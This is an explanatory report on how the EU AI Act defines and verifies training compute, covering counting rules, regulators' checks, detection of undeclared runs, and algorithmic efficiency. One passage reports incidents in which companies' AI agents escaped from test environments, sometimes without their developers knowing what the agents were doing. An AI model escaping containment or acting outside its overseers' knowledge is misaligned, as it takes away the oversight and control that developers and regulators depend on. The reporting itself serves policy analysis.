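The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. Under the narrower one, the developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. This count helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

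For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, the developer counts cumulative compute, which is broader. According to a recital of the AI Act, it includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

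Post-training compute counts in full, and the Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the main pre-training run starts as work on the same model. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 1.5 × 10^24 more for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its scores on attempted tasks, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold. The Commission expects a developer below the threshold to keep monitoring the total after release, though a company might object that the recital mentions only activities before deployment.

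Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated for use in training. If it is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the operations used to generate it, including those for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100.

This rule can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are the best tenth of 10 trillion that the company generated with a 405-billion-parameter model. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 2 × 405 billion × 10 trillion, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half of it from generating data. If the company had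 bought those tokens from a rival with a closed model, it might have to guess how many parameters that model has.

When a developer merges several models by combining their parameters, or starts from the parameters of an existing model, it must include the compute used to train them. The Commission lets developers leave out the following:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) that do not improve its capabilities
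- research runs that contribute only through what people learn from them, and failed experiments in generating data
- training the parent model in distillation, even though its outputs may make the new model much more capable
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during post-training
- recalculating intermediate results that the training program deleted to save memory.

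Developers usually do not have to count the compute used in a discarded training run, because a failed experiment leaves nothing in the final model. They do have to count the compute used to generate discarded samples of synthetic data if other samples from the same batch were used in training, because they could not have picked the best samples without generating the rest.

### The margin of error

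A developer may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must document its assumptions and uncertainties. In its notification, it gives the total to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate.

The developer compares its best estimate with the threshold, regardless of the margin. If that estimate is 8 × 10^24, the true amount could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The developer would have to keep monitoring its compute but would not yet have to notify the Commission.

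The two methods can give estimates that differ by more than 30%. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published the necessary details, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The gap should be smaller for a developer using its own records. But because the Commission accepts either method, a company close to the threshold has a reason to choose the one that gives the lower figure.

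### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

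A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a modification that large would exceed the systemic-risk threshold by itself. The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed amount because training on a given quantity of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that share and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

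If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. This limit is usually stricter than the ordinary rule, because training the original model usually took more compute than the threshold. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 is below the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 before becoming a provider, about 90 times as much as one who does not know it and cannot estimate it.

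A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

Under the one-third rule, it can be unclear who, if anyone, must notify the Commission when a modification takes a model's cumulative compute over the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it would not normally become a provider, and the first company did not make the modification. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the modification was significant.

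### The status of the guidelines in 2026

The European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. They were then a draft awaiting translation and formal adoption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission has since published them in all 24 official EU languages.

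It is unclear whether there is a later version of the guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July 2026 update, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion and mentions no change to the counting rules. The Commission's page still offered the 2025 text in May 2026, so the law firm's dates are weak evidence of a revision.

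The AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions, including some on compute thresholds and modified models. It explains that a modifier's obligations may depend on how much the model was modified and on who controls the resulting system. The CADE Project summarises these answers in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The European Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the Act, so a developer that counts compute differently will probably have to defend its method. However, the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

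### Inclusion by default

The Commission drew on advice from a pool of outside experts convened by its Joint Research Centre, and Erben and colleagues wrote their study as part of that work. They propose that a developer should at first treat every part of training as countable and exclude something only for a clear reason. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
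2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model, because they depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes, and not otherwise. The second question excludes data that, like an ordinary dataset, another developer could use just as well.

They would also require developers to calculate the total by both methods, partly because a large difference can reveal misreporting. The figure compared with the threshold would be the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product), so a company could no longer choose the method with the lower result. For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation from the model's size gives 3.8 × 10^25 and the one from chip-hours at 40% utilisation gives 4.4 × 10^25, so the geometric mean is about 4.1 × 10^25.

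The third proposed rule would reduce paperwork by not requiring developers to track minor techniques in detail if these together used less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asked about a particular one.

The proposal and the Commission's guidelines agree on pre-training, post-training and discarded experiments, but they differ elsewhere.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
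|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Training an auxiliary model | Does not count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
| Merging models by combining parameters | All the training compute counts | A shared base model counts once, plus the separate training of each version |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | All the training compute counts | Only the existing model with the most compute counts |
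| Choice of method | Either, within a 30% margin | Both, combined in a geometric mean |

The Commission's rule on synthetic data is closer to the Act. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts, but they point out that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data and which model produced it.

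### AlphaGo Zero and auxiliary models

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned to play the board game Go better than any human by playing against itself. It searched through possible continuations before each move, then trained on the moves the search favoured. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10^11 FLOP.

The search therefore used more than 500 times as much compute as the training step, and a definition limited to parameter updates would have excluded more than 99% of the total. The proposal counts the search under the second question, because the positions depended on how well the program played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another program. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but developers have begun to train language models in similar ways.

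The harder case is Tülu 405B, a language model whose post-training the research institute AllenAI has described in detail. AllenAI collected answers to prompts from its own model and several outside models. Another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded the answers, and AllenAI paired good ones with bad ones. It then trained its own model to favour the better answer in each pair, using an earlier version of the model as a reference.

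Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades, because another developer could reuse them. They would count the final training and the reference model's calculations, which are useless for any other model. These take about 8 operations per parameter per token. For 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. After this additional training, the average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

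This amount is far below the 20% limit, so AllenAI would not normally have to track it. Erben and colleagues would still let the regulator ask for it, because techniques that use so little compute can greatly improve a particular ability that matters for systemic risk.

They see no good way to include the compute used to train the outside models. OpenAI trained GPT-4o for many purposes, and nobody can say what share of that training improved the grades GPT-4o gave to Tülu's answers. Even if researchers could measure how much the grades improved Tülu, they could not reliably convert the improvement into a number of operations.

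AlphaGo Zero and Tülu both produced output that became training material. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's moves because the moves suited only that program, but they treat Tülu's answers as reusable. A language model that learns by reinforcement from its own attempts falls between these two cases, so a developer could argue for either treatment.

### Designs that fit the letter of the rule

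Every definition of training compute makes some ways of building a model appear to use less compute than others. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition creates incentives for designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting".

Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would count 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, because they doubt that such a combination gains new abilities in proportion to the compute. They admit that, under their rule, a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence that this is common or efficient, and would reconsider the rule if it became so.

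The Commission's rules have a similar weakness. In the earlier example of the 70-billion-parameter model, the company could publish its synthetic data before notifying the Commission. On a literal reading, the 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP spent generating the data would no longer count, and the total would fall from 1.4 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^24 even though the model had not changed.

Unusual number formats cause a larger discrepancy. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the size formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for large BitNet models. A BitNet model with Llama 3.1 405B's parameters and tokens would then count as about 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use, which does not measure the number of operations. The Commission counts floating-point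 operations equally whatever their precision, which gives developers less reason to choose a format for its effect on the total. It does not explain how to count operations that are not floating-point.

A strict rule can also discourage useful methods. When a developer merges two separately trained models, the compute adds up but the capabilities do not increase in proportion, so a rule that counts all the compute overstates what the merged model can do. If the regulator changes the definition to correct such a problem, a developer may find halfway through training that a technique it treated as exempt now counts.

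Erben and colleagues advise regulators to rely mainly on the hardware method and to avoid excluding particular techniques from the count. Hardware records show how much computation the chips did, but often not its purpose. To use the Commission's exclusions with this method, a developer may have to run exempt work on separate chips or estimate its share of the compute, and the regulator then has to judge that estimate too.

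## Checking a declared figure and finding undeclared training runs

A regulator can check a compute figure with little work if the developer publishes the numbers behind it. The check takes more work, though still not much, if the developer keeps those numbers private and has to hand them over on request. But if the developer may be lying, the regulator needs evidence from someone else, and much of the technology for collecting it is unfinished. Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can verify training compute therefore holds best for companies that cooperate.

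### What outsiders can check for themselves

Meta and DeepSeek published enough about Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to recalculate the models' training compute in a few minutes. Both companies also released the models' parameters, so anyone can count them. Outsiders still have to trust the companies for the number of training tokens and the chip-hours. A company that misstated one of these would have to adjust the other to match, or the compute calculated from parameters and tokens would differ from the compute calculated from chip-hours.

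Erben and colleagues say that developers rarely report training compute and that those who do often leave out how they measured it. For closed models, research groups such as Epoch AI have to estimate the missing quantities. Epoch's researchers found that the hardware and model-size methods typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most, even when some of the inputs are guesses. This agreement supports the formulas, but both estimates can still be wrong if the guesses are wrong.

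GPT-4 shows how much the guesses matter. OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, but Erben and colleagues cite a report that the company used about 25,000 A100 chips. They also say that the largest training runs usually last two to four months. With the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, an outsider gets:

- 25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second = 7.8 × 10^18 per second at peak
- 60 days at 20% utilisation = 8 × 10^24 FLOP
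- 120 days at 60% utilisation = 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The highest result is six times the lowest. The lowest is below the EU threshold of 10^25, but most of the range is above it, so GPT-4 probably crossed the threshold. This information alone could not prove that it did.

Training compute is harder to estimate for newer closed models because companies do more post-training and disclose little about it. It is unclear whether anyone has published a well-founded figure for the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders also cannot say with much confidence how many models exceed the threshold. Using Epoch's data, Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Some of that spread comes from the uncertainty of forecasting, but a regulator could not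 plan its work around such a wide range.

### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own tasks. Lawyers may answer for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they submit.

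The Commission's power to obtain records under Article 91 covers providers that claim to be below 10^25 FLOP, which is useful because a company that wanted to avoid the systemic-risk duties would make that claim. However, the article mentions only providers of models, so the Commission cannot use it to obtain records from a cloud company that rents out chips but offers no model of its own.

The Commission first used the power in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. A Commission spokesman said the requests covered copyright as well as safety and security, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the safety questions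 covered independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft.

None of these accounts mentions training compute. The Commission did not name the recipients, and it may have asked about compute without this being reported, but there is no public sign that it has audited anyone's compute count.

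The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November, after several incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A company can hardly overlook a large training run, because it has to pay for the chips. But it can still fail to report one, and a regulator that relies on reports would then depend on the press to discover it.

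### The records behind the number

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code of practice, contains most of the figures a regulator needs. Companies that use the form keep it themselves. The AI Office sees an entry only after requesting it, and it may request only what is strictly necessary for its task. The form gives neither the public nor companies that build on the model access to the compute figure.

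| Quantity | What the form records | What the regulator still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total number, to two significant figures | How many are active for each token |
| Training tokens | Size of the training data, to two significant figures | How many times the model trained on the data |
| Chips and time | Days of use for each type of chip, to one significant figure | More exact figures |
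| Peak speed | Nothing directly, but the type of chip is known | Which number format the chips used |
| Utilisation | Nothing directly | The average for each phase of training |
| Training compute | Total FLOP, to two significant figures, and the method | The calculation, including what the company left out |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, if the company can estimate them | Whether the company measured the figure or derived it from chip use |

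These gaps can change the result. For DeepSeek-V3, calculating from the total number of parameters on the form would give a compute figure 18 times too high. Rounding causes a smaller error. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B equal 1.285 million chip-days, which the form would let a company record as 1 × 10^6. At 40% utilisation, this rounding alone lowers the hardware estimate from 4.4 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

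Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the number of working chips and their utilisation, together with the total running time, so the regulator does not need the log of every chip. Individual logs would be long and full of interruptions, because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues also point out that companies usually consider such summary figures less sensitive than a model's design or training data.

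A company that notifies the Commission before training can report only a plan. Erben and colleagues think the best time to notify is when the company commits its chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then it has usually finished its small test runs, and it can report how many chips each phase will use, what utilisation it expects, and the shortest and longest time the run will take. Once training ends, the regulator can compare the plan with the records and ask about any large difference.

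### Comparing the estimates

Suppose a company declares 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a new language model and says that it is therefore below the EU threshold. Its records list 100 billion active parameters, 12 trillion training tokens and 400,000 days of H100 use, with 16-bit arithmetic. The regulator calculates:

- from the model's size, 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- from the chips at peak speed, 400,000 × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP
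- from the chips at 40% utilisation, 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The first result agrees with the declaration, but the hardware estimate is almost twice as high and puts the model over the threshold. The two results would match if the chips had averaged 21% of their peak speed, which is low but possible. The company may also have used the same chips for failed experiments, which it does not have to count, or for reinforcement learning, which it must count. The regulator would next ask for the measured utilisation and a list of the other work done on those chips.

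Erben and colleagues suggest that a more than tenfold difference would be evidence of non-compliance. The company in this example would easily pass that test. A tenfold limit can expose an absurd declaration, but close to the threshold a regulator has to pursue much smaller differences. The regulator can't treat these as proof of fraud, because honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two.

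Energy use can also be checked against the declared chip-days. If each H100 draws 700 watts, 400,000 chip-days take about 6,700 megawatt-hours. Cooling and other equipment would add to that, but if the company had used 20,000 megawatt-hours, it probably used more chips, or ran them for longer, than it said. This check works only if the company measured its electricity use. The documentation form allows a company without measurements to estimate energy from its computing resources, and that estimate would repeat any error in the chip-days.

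These comparisons need little more than a spreadsheet and someone who understands training runs. The AI Office should be able to manage that, although only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The comparisons are good at finding mistakes and careless understatement but much weaker against fraud, because the company supplies every figure and can make them all consistently too low. Erben and colleagues say the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to confirm the figures directly.

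### What cloud companies can confirm

Developers often rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator find out from them what sort of work the customer was doing and how much.

The arrangement of a customer's chips is evidence of what they are being used for. Training a large model requires tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them, while a developer can run a finished model for users on smaller groups of chips in different places. A customer that rents a large, tightly connected cluster for two months is probably training a model. Cloud companies could classify the work more precisely from the chips' activity, using either hand-written rules or a machine-learning classifier.

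The amount of work is harder to establish, because billing records show which chips a customer had available but not everything the chips did. The records therefore give an upper limit on the size of a training run. A customer that rented 2,000 H100s for 60 days could have performed 1.0 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, or about 6 × 10^24 at 60% utilisation, so it almost certainly did not cross the EU threshold on those chips. A customer that rented 10,000 for the same period could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 at 60% utilisation, so the records don't show whether it crossed the threshold. Data on the traffic between chips would narrow the estimate.

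Billing records are valuable because they come from a company that is not subject to the systemic-risk duties. That advantage disappears when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as with Google's Gemini models. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it.

Little technical work is needed, since the cloud companies already collect much of the data. The main obstacle to obtaining it is legal. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to apply its law abroad or reach agreements with countries such as the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records and submits them as proof. An honest developer close to the threshold would have good reason to do so, but a dishonest one could refuse without committing an offence,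 although its refusal might look suspicious.

### Unusually strong benchmark results

A regulator can also check a declared figure against the model's performance. More pre-training compute usually means lower loss, and loss helps to predict benchmark scores, so a very strong score may indicate that the developer used more compute than it declared. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks on models supposedly well below the threshold. It requires no confidential information, and the regulator can run the tests on any model on sale.

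The result is only a rough guide, because a small error in the loss produces a large error in the compute. In the earlier example of a scaling law, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). If a regulator underestimates that loss by 10%, it overestimates the compute by a factor of 0.9^(−1/0.15), or about two. Converting benchmark scores to loss adds more error.

A high score also has innocent explanations. The developer may have better data or methods than its rivals, or it may have trained the model on answers from a stronger one. Suppose a company declares 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that performs like others trained with 5 × 10^25. The regulator should ask for the records but should not presume the count is false. If the count is right, the regulator has still found a model that may need attention for its capabilities.

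A low score is weak evidence that a model's training compute was under the threshold, because a developer that wasted compute on poor data could be well over it and still have a mediocre model.

### When a 30% error matters

The European Commission allows developers a 30% error in the total training compute they report, partly because some of them have to estimate it before training ends. For most models, an error of that size has no legal effect. If a developer reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25, a range entirely above the European threshold and below the American one.

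An error within the margin can keep a model out of the EU's systemic-risk category only if the reported figure is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. If the figures for all models between 10^23 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 4% would fall in that interval. A developer that keeps building larger models will also soon exceed it. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to five-fold a year, and at that rate the largest runs grow by 30% in about two months. The error would therefore usually delay a developer's classification by about two months.

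A company could, however, stay out of the category indefinitely by planning runs of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, and always choosing the lower of two defensible estimates. The same problem arises between 7.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP under the laws of California and New York, where it is more serious because the threshold is a fixed definition. An unusual number of declarations slightly below either threshold would be a reason to examine those developers first.

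Decisions about what to count can cause much larger errors than measurement does. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, including the company's private synthetic data raised the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor with limited time would do better to ask what a company left out than to argue over a few percentage points of utilisation.

### Runs that nobody has declared

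Checking declared figures cannot catch a developer that reports nothing. To find such a developer, a regulator has to know who controls enough chips and what those chips have been used for. The most detailed survey of the options is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 interviews with experts. The paper is about agreements between rival states, each of which might go to great lengths to cheat. The European Commission has an easier task in one respect, because a company has to offer its model for sale to earn money from it in the EU, and the Commission can then see that the model exists.

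| Method | State in late 2026 | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying large cloud customers | Executive Order 14110 called for a version of it, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025 | A legal duty on cloud companies, most of whose data centres are outside the EU |
| Register of large clusters | The same order required companies to report very large clusters; researchers can still use public announcements | A legal duty on owners or chip sellers, and similar laws abroad |
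| Whistleblower protection | In EU law, and the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act | A secure channel and staff to follow up reports |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | Proposed in research | A data centre both sides trust, and access to the developer's data and code |
| Sensors and network taps in data centres | Simulations and small tests of sensors | New devices, the right to install them, and protection for company secrets |
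| Logging by the chips themselves | Some of the underlying security features are common, but not the full system | Cooperation from chip makers and governments, and perhaps new chips |

A cloud company would have to establish who is behind any customer that rents more than a set amount of compute, much as rules against money laundering require banks to know who their clients are. According to Erben and colleagues, the records could include the customer's corporate structure, its owners and the purpose of the work. The regulator could consult these records when it suspected that a company was selling an undeclared model, or the cloud company could be required to report such cases itself. Few customers rent chips on this scale, so the paperwork would probably be modest. The American version covered only foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

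A customer register does not cover companies that own their chips, so a regulator could also keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Some companies announce what they have bought, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s. Chip sellers could report large sales, and satellite images or electricity use could reveal undisclosed sites. Erben and colleagues consider this kind of surveillance intrusive and would use it only as a last resort against companies under strong suspicion.

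The minimum size for registering a cluster has to suit the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters with a peak capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days and the European threshold of 10^25 in about three. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would not have had to be reported under the order, though it can reach the European threshold in a month. Even 800 H100s could do so in a year. An EU register would therefore have to include far more clusters than the American one, and the number would grow as chips became faster.

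### Employees and customers as sources

A large training run is hard to hide from a company's own staff, since engineers know how long it took and the finance department knows what it cost. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act. Their reports can help expose both undeclared runs and false figures in a company's declarations.

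Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are less sure how well they work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are to the company. Staff interviews have the same advantages, but their effectiveness depends on how well people can lie. The EU directive binds member states, so it is likely to offer less to an engineer in California or Hangzhou than to one in Paris.

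Companies that build products on another firm's model can also complain to the AI Office if they think the firm has broken the Act. The complaint must give reasons and, according to commentary on Mondaq, could lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. These customers know the model well but do not see its training records, so they are more likely to notice surprising capabilities or missing documents than a false compute figure.

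### Accounting for every chip

If a regulator does not trust the developer at all, it can ask for an account of everything the developer's chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". According to the paper, a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold by showing that none of its recorded workloads belonged to such a run, and that the recorded operations added up to the full capacity of its data centres. Any shortfall would be compute that the developer might have used in secret.

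The lower the threshold, the more exact the account has to be. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year. A training run of 10^25 operations is 0.8% of that, so the account would have to be accurate to within 1% to rule one out. For a run of 10^26, accuracy to within 8% would be enough. Since utilisation can vary by far more than 1% between tasks, an outside body would struggle to enforce the European threshold against a large and uncooperative company by this method alone.

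*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to reduce the accounting. An operator could divide its chips into small groups and limit the speed of the connections between them, so that chips in different groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train one large model together in the usual way. The regulator would have to check the connections but wouldn't need to know about every task. The operator would lose some flexibility in how it uses the chips, which is a real drawback for a company that alternates between training and serving customers.

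### Repeating part of the training

Accounting for a developer's chips is of little use if the developer can describe a training run as something else. An inspector could address this by repeating a sample of the work. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, containing the data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the parameters saved along the way. The inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training from the first, and checks that the result matches the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* traces the idea to several papers, including a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit.

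Repeating 1% of a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 12 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. At Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $560,000. That is a reasonable price for auditing a frontier model, but too much to spend on every model near the threshold. The developer would also have to expose its data and code, which is why the proposals place the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues still consider detecting code and data designed to pass such a test dishonestly to be an open problem.

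As Erben and colleagues summarise it, Shavit's proposal went beyond transcripts by having chips log their own activity, regulators regularly inspect the logs, and supply-chain monitoring show where the chips were. If every country and chip maker took part, the system could expose both understated figures and undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that the technology was not yet available. Baker and colleagues likewise expected that, until research had made substantial progress, people could circumvent both the systems built into chips and the devices attached to them.

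### Detecting training from electricity use

Sensors may be ready sooner than new chips, because an inspector can add them to an existing data centre. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many thousands of times, and the chips' electricity use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method for detecting this rhythm in a whole site's power supply. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference but had not otherwise tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The method needs only two power readings per second.

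They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one was at all effective, and the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small training experiments, an operator who hid the rhythm this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. If that held for large models, hiding a run would take enough extra compute for about one to three more runs.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea on real equipment, using a sensor around a supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current a chip drew while idle, training or running a finished model. A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short intervals in which the chip was doing prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about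 three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That rate may be too high for a large site. If each of 10,000 chips had its own sensor, and each sensor gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although they could combine the signals and ignore isolated alarms. The method also depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault.

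Both experiments tested whether training was taking place at all. This is simpler than applying the AI Act's threshold, because the Act permits training and the threshold concerns the number of operations used to train a particular model. An inspector who detected a training run would still have to estimate its length, the number of chips and their utilisation, and then find out which model it had produced.

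## How algorithmic efficiency weakens the link between compute and capability

Training compute, even when counted correctly, becomes a weaker indicator of a model's capability each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations through better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. The legal threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while developers need less and less compute to produce abilities that once required that much.

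### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers express a gain in efficiency as a multiplier. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to match what an older method did with 10^25, the gain is tenfold. Multiplying a model's actual compute by this gain gives its "effective compute", so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP relative to the old one. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a highly promising measure for regulation, but a regulator would first need a multiplier that experts agree on.

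Researchers have three main ways to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency, and these have produced very different answers. They can fit a statistical model to the records of many past AI models, track the least compute any model has needed to reach a chosen test score, or run experiments that train small models with and without a particular improvement.

### Estimates from past models

The standard historical estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard collections of text. It adds a yearly growth rate for both parameters and data to the usual scaling law, so that a newer model behaves as if it had more of both than it really has. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every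 8 months. The 95% confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of between 1.8 and 5 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to recent progress.

A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the formula

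score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and the best model in the paper has 2.65.

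To separate better methods from more compute, the researchers assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

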